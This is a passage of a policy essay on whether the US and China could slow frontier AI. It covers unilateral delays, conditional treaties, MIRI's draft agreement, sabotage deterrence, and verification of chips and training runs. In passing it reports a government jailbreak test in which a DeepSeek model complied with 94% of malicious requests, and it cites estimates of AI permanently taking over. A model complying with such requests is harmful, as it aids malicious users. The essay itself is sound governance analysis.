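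| Restraint | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 3–6 days | A model of a given size, on Alexander's figures |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities, according to Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI advances | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research, according to Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
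| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research, according to Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |

The delays in the table come from uncertain models and refer to different milestones, so they give only a sense of scale. The top three are small even compared with Raschka's 93 days. The 60-day wait could use up all of that lead, but it would fit within the six to 12 months Amodei describes.

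People who want a halt see the same numbers as proof that such measures are useless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He sees Amodei as offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Häggström and the critics who worry about China probably agree that a 14-day wait changes little. A measure that barely affects the lead will usually do little to delay the danger, unless it makes the extra time safer. Anthropic's delay might do that if better security stops thieves, including Chinese ones, from stealing its next model.

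### The argument for widening the lead first

Anthropic made the fullest case against unilateral restraint in May 2026, six months before it announced its own delay. Its paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has stopped chip smuggling, prevented Chinese companies from using restricted chips in overseas data centres, and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the second, the US government has done none of this, and Chinese models are level with American ones or only a few months behind.

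The main danger the paper describes is political. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could remove that limit on their power. Anthropic adds that if a Chinese laboratory had developed a model like Mythos first, the Party would have had first use of a system that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies under pressure would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. It does not trust Chinese laboratories to compensate for this. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

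This is a serious argument against a long halt by one country, but a much weaker one against safety rules that place little burden on developers. It also partly supports the campaigners, because a lead of 18 months would let the United States slow down for a year and still be ahead. Amodei now seems to want to use the lead this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for slower progress but still describes stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

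Lifland answers that even a large lead is too short. The AI Futures Project expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, not one or two. If so, the United States will eventually need China's cooperation, no matter how well it enforces its chip controls.

Anthropic also believes that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. It is at least as plausible that a large lead would make talks harder, because the country behind has more reason to keep racing in the model by Roussel and colleagues, and the *Qiushi* essay blamed export controls for damaging trust. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China with almost religious certainty. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make its figures wrong.

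### Whether China would follow

The calculations so far assume that China carries on at the same speed whatever the United States does, which supporters of acting first dispute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

The effect is probably real, but it wouldn't preserve the lead during a complete pause. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and stops for a year. Chinese companies can still copy the models that Americans have already released, so they draw level after six months. If half of their progress had depended on copying, they would then move at half speed and finish the year three months ahead instead of six. A slowdown that kept American models in front would do better, because Chinese companies would depend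 on slower American progress the whole time.

The other hope is that restraint would persuade Beijing to negotiate. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The plan limits how much the United States could lose, but officials would have to recognise failure before the country lost its lead. Beijing could also drag out the talks while its companies caught up.

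A little evidence suggests that American behaviour affects the debate in China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting during the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, held just as the White House released an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A visible American sacrifice might help those same people, but one remark is weak evidence of what China's leaders would do.

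Many people inside the industry do not want to rely on unilateral restraint. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but not to start a slowdown alone. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

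In an illustration that the AI Futures Project calls highly uncertain, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk that AI permanently takes over. If the United States alone regulated AI strictly but stayed ahead of China, the risk would fall to about 40%. If those numbers are anywhere near right, acting first is well worth doing, but it still leaves a danger that no government would accept in any other industry.

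### What legislators have done so far

None of the United States, Britain and Canada has banned the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's founder counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers in a coalition, which is an achievement for a small campaign. But the two national parliaments have roughly 1,900 members, so the coalition has less than a tenth of the votes. Its members have also agreed only that they want binding limits, which might fall well short of a ban.

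In the United States, the states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. Opponents set up a website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. California and New York have since enacted milder laws that rely mostly on disclosure. Alexander expects laws of this kind to cost about 1% of what companies spend on training. Ball had opposed SB 1047, but he supported California's later law after newer models convinced him that the risk of biological and cyber attacks had grown.

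Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that companies must put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. Their bill is closer to Tegmark's standards than to a ban. Congress has passed neither it nor the data-centre moratorium, and President Trump has said that he will leave AI regulation as it is. Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block the training of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk. This power could become a prohibition in practice, but an administration that feared losing to China would be unlikely to use it.

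Britain and Canada could prohibit first with much less fear of giving China the lead, because American companies do most of the West's work on the largest models. A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but the company could move the forbidden research to California, so the ban would achieve little unless the United States adopted one too.

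## Making restraint conditional and punishing violations

A conditional agreement removes the risk of going first. Countries sign it, but their obligations begin only once a specified group of other countries has joined, so American companies could keep working until Chinese companies had to stop too.

### Who has to join, and when the duties begin

Leahy and Alfour do not say how many members would form their "critical mass". That threshold can determine whether a treaty takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by 11 countries, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the gases it controlled. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 countries that it names. Thirty years later, it is still not in force because nine of them have not ratified it.

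A share of the world's compute would be a poor trigger for bringing an AI agreement into force. If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, as Scott Alexander estimated, the agreement could meet a two-thirds threshold without China. Requiring every country with a large data centre to join would give each of them a veto. A sensible rule would probably name the United States, China and the few places that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them.

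One of those places is Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, used an article in TIME to propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which duties would also depend on the state of the technology. Members, including at least the United States and China, would keep developing AI until it came too close to loss of control, and would then halt any potentially unsafe training. Public AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. A developer could continue if it showed that its model's risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000. *International Agreements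 on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and also recommended a conditional treaty.

China would give up almost nothing on the day it signed such a treaty, which makes signing easier but weaker evidence that it would comply. The difficulty would come later, when an American institute might judge a model dangerous that a Chinese institute considers safe. Negotiators would also have to decide whether all countries stop when the first one reaches the line or each stops when it gets there itself. If the United States were three months ahead, a joint stop would leave China in second place, while separate stops would let it catch up about three months later. The United States would presumably prefer the first rule and China the second.

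Scher and colleagues object to waiting at all. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a company has trained a dangerous model, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

Conditional entry protects a country only until its duties begin. After that, a government that complies can still lose to one that cheats. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states can change what each stands to gain or lose when their survival is at stake. A conditional agreement therefore needs checks and a way to limit the damage when one side breaks the agreement.

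### A schedule of matched steps

Small matched steps limit how much either side can lose at once. MIRI's staged plan starts with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then exchange confidential lists of data centres and give notice of large training runs before accepting any limit on training.

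MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that, as another early step, the US and Chinese governments could stop companies from openly releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities. Each government could check this by looking at what the other's companies published. China would give up more, because its companies openly release far more of their best models, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return.

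The schedule below combines these ideas, using invented dates and amounts. Suppose each country needs two months to discover that the other has resumed forbidden work, and one more month to restart its own. If one country cheats, the other loses three months of normal progress multiplied by the share it had given up.

| Step | The United States gives up | China gives up | Loss if the other side stops complying |
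|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6: declare large data centres and training runs | Secrecy about its largest projects | The same, including how many foreign chips it has | Information that it cannot take back |
| Months 6–12: no open release of dangerous models | A batch of advanced chips, sold to monitored Chinese sites | Foreign users of its best open-weight models | For the US, the chips; for China, six months of lost users |
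| Months 12–18: slow frontier progress by a quarter | A quarter of its progress | A quarter of its progress | About three weeks of progress |
| Months 18–24: slow it by half | Half of its progress | Half of its progress | About six weeks |
| From month 24: halt | Its lead, if China has caught up, or the chance to extend it | The chance to overtake | Three months |

At the last step, a secret Chinese restart could erase an American lead of three months, and a secret American one could double it. These are upper estimates, since a secret project would probably move more slowly than an open one. At the earlier steps, either country could lose at most a few weeks of progress before it responded.

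The arithmetic stops being useful when superintelligence is close. If three months of secret work were enough to build it, nearly all the danger would lie in the last step, and a government that planned to cheat would do best to comply fully until then. Compliance in the first 18 months would show that the procedures worked, but it would give much less evidence of what either government would do at the end.

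The pace is also optimistic, since the two governments took nearly as long just to get from the Lima understanding to an incident channel. Bourgon doesn't think there are 10 or 20 years to build up slowly.

### Leaving the agreement

In ordinary arms control, the main penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. This threat is weaker in an agreement on superintelligence, because a country that resumes the race to punish cheating also increases the danger to itself.

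In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues therefore try to make leaving unattractive. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave with 90 days' notice, but the draft would require 12 months, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The country would still face the agreement's penalties, including force, if it later worked towards superintelligence.

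This would stop a country from collecting chips as a member and then leaving with them. But a government that had decided to build superintelligence would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres before leaving. To join, China would also have to accept that leaving would mean losing an industry it has spent years building.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chip clusters. These switches would make a sudden exit from the agreement much harder, but neither side is likely to accept them soon because a hostile government could use them to shut down a large part of its rival's economy during an unrelated dispute.

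### What would bring China in

China's largest gain would be an end to the American project. It would no longer have to fear that an American company might reach superintelligence first, and Washington would no longer have to fear the same of China. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison works only if both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some theoretical support. In Root's game models for RAND, risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

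MIRI's draft would also give Beijing far more influence than it has over any existing AI rules, including a veto on the governing council. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Chinese official could therefore stop a medium-sized training run in Texas. That should satisfy Chinese scholars who refuse to be "folded passively" into American frameworks, but it would be very hard to get through the US Senate.

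The remaining incentive is access to chips and to the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would let only members own or operate the chips that need supervision, and members could keep using existing models. This would be a strong reason for most countries to join, but China needs this access less because it makes its own chips and models, though its chips are still worse than the best American ones.

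### Chip controls as a bargaining counter

The US already withholds advanced AI chips that China wants. Miotti notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them, and Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. The US has also begun to restrict models. According to Miotti, it used export controls in 2026 to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company had to switch the model off.

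A restriction is useful in bargaining only if the government that imposed it would lift it in exchange for something. American supporters of chip controls mostly defend them as a way to stay ahead, a goal China could satisfy only by staying behind. The latest controls came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so Beijing could easily take them for containment. Chris McGuire's view that pressure brings China to the table and *Qiushi*'s complaint that it destroys trust may both be correct, because controls can make Beijing want a deal and also doubt that Washington would honour one.

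A more convincing offer would specify how many chips China would get for each data centre it opened to inspectors. Washington would have to make this offer fairly soon, because it would lose value as Chinese chips improve.

Chips offered as a reward for joining would need monitoring from the day they arrived, because they could shorten China's breakout time if it later decided to cheat. In May, Washington cleared each approved Chinese company to buy 75,000 H200s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips would reach MIRI's limit for a single training run in about nine hours.

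### Who could punish China, or the United States

Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls against countries that build data centres above a certain level, and sanctions, tariffs or embargoes against those that automate too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI into military command. They also assert a right of self-defence. If that right exists today, the United States and China could each claim it against the other, because companies in both countries are already pursuing superintelligence.

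MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, has a fuller procedure. A member that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, could each block a finding against themselves. The collective penalties would therefore work only against other countries. The draft also lets any member act alone on "credible evidence", with force as a last resort and a review by the council afterwards, but an attacker on the council could block a finding against itself in that review too.

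The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious violations, the sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea to chips. Bourgon described to Clearer Thinking a chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed, perhaps every month. If both governments had to approve each renewal, either could shut the chips down by refusing, without a vote or a military strike. Bourgon thinks most of the technology exists, but engineers still have to make such chips hard enough to tamper with. The system would also not restrain chips that China secretly made for itself, because they would not need a licence to work.

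General sanctions would be much harder to sustain against China. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China answered with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which American factories need. By mid-May the two governments had agreed to cut most of the tariff increases. A larger coalition would have more power, but its members would give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

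Sanctions are also slow. Nearly nine years passed between the first UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme and the 2015 deal, and North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite two decades of sanctions. Sanctions might persuade a reluctant government to join an agreement or discourage it from leaving, but they would not stop a project that needed only a few more months. Withholding chip-making machines and their spare parts is more promising, because it directly slows the forbidden work and costs the coalition less.

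The draft's final penalty is force, which can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and strikes on AI hardware, but not annexation or regime change. Its precedents for sabotage and bombing are attacks on Iran and Iraq, neither of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

The legal claim is doubtful too. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A treaty could settle the question among its members, since they would agree in advance to accept such attacks.

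That agreement would have to bind the United States as well. American companies are ahead, so they would probably reach a forbidden capability first. The United States would have to promise not to retaliate if China destroyed an American data centre as the agreement allowed. It has refused much smaller concessions in the past. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds, and the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Campaigners who promise American politicians that China will face severe penalties will probably be asked whether the United States would face them too.

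### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists expect the great powers to threaten each other's AI projects even without a signed agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a policy based on this threat. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

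Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument that great powers, fearing for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, will stop that rival with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its chips and power supply. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to develop superintelligence. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) allows that such a standoff may arise by default. It would be stable only if each country could see the other's project clearly enough and reliably sabotage it.

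The proposal answers part of the China objection, because it doesn't require China to sign an agreement or be honest. But Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that it would deter anyone, because a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try.

In the earlier payoff example, racing against a restrained rival was worth 45 at a 5% risk of losing control. If sabotage succeeds 80% of the time and returns the racer to 0, racing is still worth 9. Successful sabotage would have to leave the racer below about −11 to make holding back the better choice. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined racer, who would have to spend heavily on protection and would progress more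 slowly.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to strike. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress reliably than the proposal assumes. With poor information, each side might attack too early for fear of being too late. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

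Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their policy. They propose reducing the dangers with talks, inspections and a known series of escalating responses that starts well below an airstrike. Their clearest red line is AI research that runs with no human involvement. They expect getting from there to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving time to act. They also argue that a red line can work without being precise, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out.

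They are right that a government might attack a rival's project even if nobody had named the policy. But a public threat adds to the danger, because leaders may then feel obliged to carry it out on weak evidence. The red line is also unclear, because AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when people had stopped contributing.

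The threat could become more dangerous with time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if countries made their AI projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles. MIRI's draft also ultimately relies on a threat of force, but tries to make it safer by defining the forbidden work, listing the sites and giving the accused a chance to explain. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to such an agreement, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections.

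Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the other. He therefore argues that the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps investing and prepares society to withstand AI disasters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over limits on the pace of AI.

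This is a reasonable plan for a long series of survivable accidents and attacks, but it offers little protection if people lose control of a superintelligence, which is the campaigners' main fear. It would also be hard to combine with a treaty like MIRI's. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it in a first strike. Scher and colleagues want both countries to gather their chips in a limited number of declared sites, so that each can inspect the other's and, if necessary, disable them.

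## Checking limits on chips, data centres and training runs

Gathering AI chips at declared sites reassures a rival only if the rival can check that few chips are elsewhere. Campaigners think this is possible because the hardware is scarce and hard to hide in bulk. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the job into finding existing chips, tracking every new chip from the factory, and making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to be the first of these to fail as the amount of computing needed to break the rules falls.

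### Few factories and hot buildings

The supply of AI chips has other bottlenecks besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading chips need, and no other company can match TSMC's large-scale packaging of memory and processors. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think only two or three plants run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips.

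Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A government that wanted hidden chips would have to divert them from a known factory, buy them from smugglers, or leave some of its existing chips out of its declaration.

Large data centres are also hard to disguise because they produce so much heat. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of the very largest commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100s, and a row of cooling towers beside one that small would look suspicious.

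Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that detects data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

### What MIRI's draft would require

Under MIRI's draft, each country has 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and any serial numbers. Countries update it at least every 90 days.

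In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. The register now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a company would have to register a cluster of ten H200s. Under the original rule, it could have owned 16 without registering them.

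Owners would keep their chips but have to house them at declared sites. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, with added monitoring. Clusters with less computing capacity than 1,000 H100 chips would move into larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips again would require approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since a country could otherwise report working chips as scrap and keep them.

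Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft is stricter about chip-making machines, which members could sell to one another only if the United States and China both agreed. Otherwise, a country could build up a chip industry while a member, then leave the agreement and keep producing chips for years.

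The version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 still bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The full draft also limits further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because companies have already released many powerful models that nobody can withdraw. MIRI's ban would cover runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model.

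A developer planning a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show inspectors all its training code and data beforehand, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites, at least at the start. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another member can meanwhile search people and vehicles as they leave. However, the council's consensus rule also applies to these inspections, so the United States or China could refuse one on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but the other government would still not know what was in the building.

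### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 can in theory perform about 990 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a common 16-bit number format. If a real training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while a thousand would take 29 days.

Scher and colleagues use a faster rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, because developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process more quickly. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to reach the amount of computation MIRI would ban, and roughly how much power it would need at 1 kilowatt per chip.

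| H100s | Power | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second | Time at MIRI's faster rate | When MIRI wants such clusters under monitoring |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2, for clusters just above this size |

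MIRI's deadlines closely match its estimates of how soon each cluster could finish a forbidden run. A thousand chips could finish such a run in 12 days, so MIRI plans to have clusters of that size under monitoring by day 10. The deadlines for small clusters are optimistic, though, and MIRI's documents aren't fully consistent. The treaty text requires a complete register within 120 days, but the accompanying plan allows up to two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

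A site with 1,000 chips is the hardest case. At the 2025 price it would cost about $31 million, which is very little for a government. It would draw about 1 MW, and its air-cooled chillers would look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Daily satellite photographs could show nothing unusual while the chips inside completed a forbidden training run each month.

Electricity records would not help much either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about that much. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which is enough to follow up good tips but far too few to search every site that uses that much electricity.

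At MIRI's limits, counting chips therefore matters more than watching buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also advises governments to track chips rather than hope to detect rogue data centres.

Satellites would be much more useful under a higher limit. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre both set the ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. At the slower rate in the table, 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach that limit, and 100,000 chips would need nine and a half months. Finishing sooner would require a site of more than 100 MW, which is very hard to hide.

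MIRI's low limit leaves a margin for unpredictable dangers and better training methods, but it makes verification much harder. Even MIRI's own rules may not be enough to enforce the limit on further training of existing models, since 16 unregistered H100s could exceed it in about six months.

### How well anyone can count chips today

Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has identified the sites that hold about 15% of them and the companies that own 15.7 million. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere.

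Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, still enough for a thousand hidden clusters of 1,000 chips each. Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to worry as American ones, because most of the chips without a named owner are outside China.

Governments would start with better information than Epoch has. They can compel sellers to hand over records, question the technicians who install servers, and compare the number of chips a company bought with the number it registered. MIRI also suggests that governments buy chips from owners who might otherwise hide them.

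These methods would work well against a company hiding chips from its own government. If the government itself were hiding them, its police and tax records would be much less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say they don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the main issue in the China objection.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are, because a chip that answers users' questions looks the same from outside as one that trains a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), proposes six largely independent ways to check. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between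 chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't show that anyone could police a cluster of 20 chips.

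One of the simpler technical methods is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model spreads one calculation over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Answering users requires much less communication. If inspectors capped the network speed, a data centre could keep serving customers but would be very slow at training.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from July 2026, describes a working prototype of a cap on interconnect bandwidth, tested on real AI chips. Image and video generation, which might have needed too much bandwidth, ran within the cap. The cap also withstood basic attempts to get round it, including a training method called DiLoCo that communicates less often. These results are encouraging for enforcing the cap on ordinary companies, but they are weaker evidence about a state, which would try harder to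 evade it.

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save the model at regular intervals and record the data used in each interval. An inspector would pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the model saved at its start, and check whether the result matched the next saved version. If the developer had faked 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 random ones would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. In a run with 1,000 intervals, this would use about 6% of the original compute.

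That would show whether a declared run was genuine, but not whether the same chips had also done something else. Inspectors would have to compare the work they could confirm with everything the site could have done. At the slower rate, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a month. If the inspectors' accounts were wrong by 10%, they could miss a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At a site with 100,000 chips, they could miss a run of that size with an error of 1%.

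Future chips could include mechanisms that report their location and activity. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable government trying to cheat in secret, and another year or two to fit them to existing chips. Weaker versions could be available within months.

Trust is also a problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a reporting system designed only by Americans, and Washington would probably reject one from Huawei.

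| Tool | What it can establish | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | How many chips a buyer received | Usable now for most Western chips | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| On-site inspectors | How many chips are present, and whether they are off | Usable now | Running chips all look alike |
| Satellite pictures | Where the largest data centres are | Usable now above about 10 MW | Smaller sites look ordinary |
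| Power and network monitoring | Whether activity fits what the operator declared | Needs more research and testing | Small errors can conceal a forbidden run |
| Limits on connections | That a site is badly suited to large training runs | Working prototype | Tested only against basic evasion |
| Repeating parts of a run | That a declared run was genuine | Needs more research and computers that both sides trust | Doesn't reveal undeclared work |
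| Chip-based reporting | Where chips are and what they are doing | Two to five years for a robust version | Neither country trusts the other's chips |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This Oxford-led study makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* is gloomier and predicts that an agreement would hardly slow training until researchers had perfected several of these checks.

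MIRI, by contrast, says its agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The difference comes largely from MIRI's rule that operators must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without new technology, but both countries would lose the use of those chips. A treaty signed this year might therefore require them to shut down much of their AI industry until better verification tools arrived, which makes either country much less likely to sign.

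### China's own chips

China designs and makes some of its own AI chips, so Western supply-chain records give an incomplete count of its chips. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces chips for it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this industry but still think governments could monitor chip production.

Outsiders disagree about how many chips Huawei makes. In June 2025 an American export-control official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. The two figures for 2025 differ by around 100,000 chips, a hundred times as many as a forbidden month-long training run would need.

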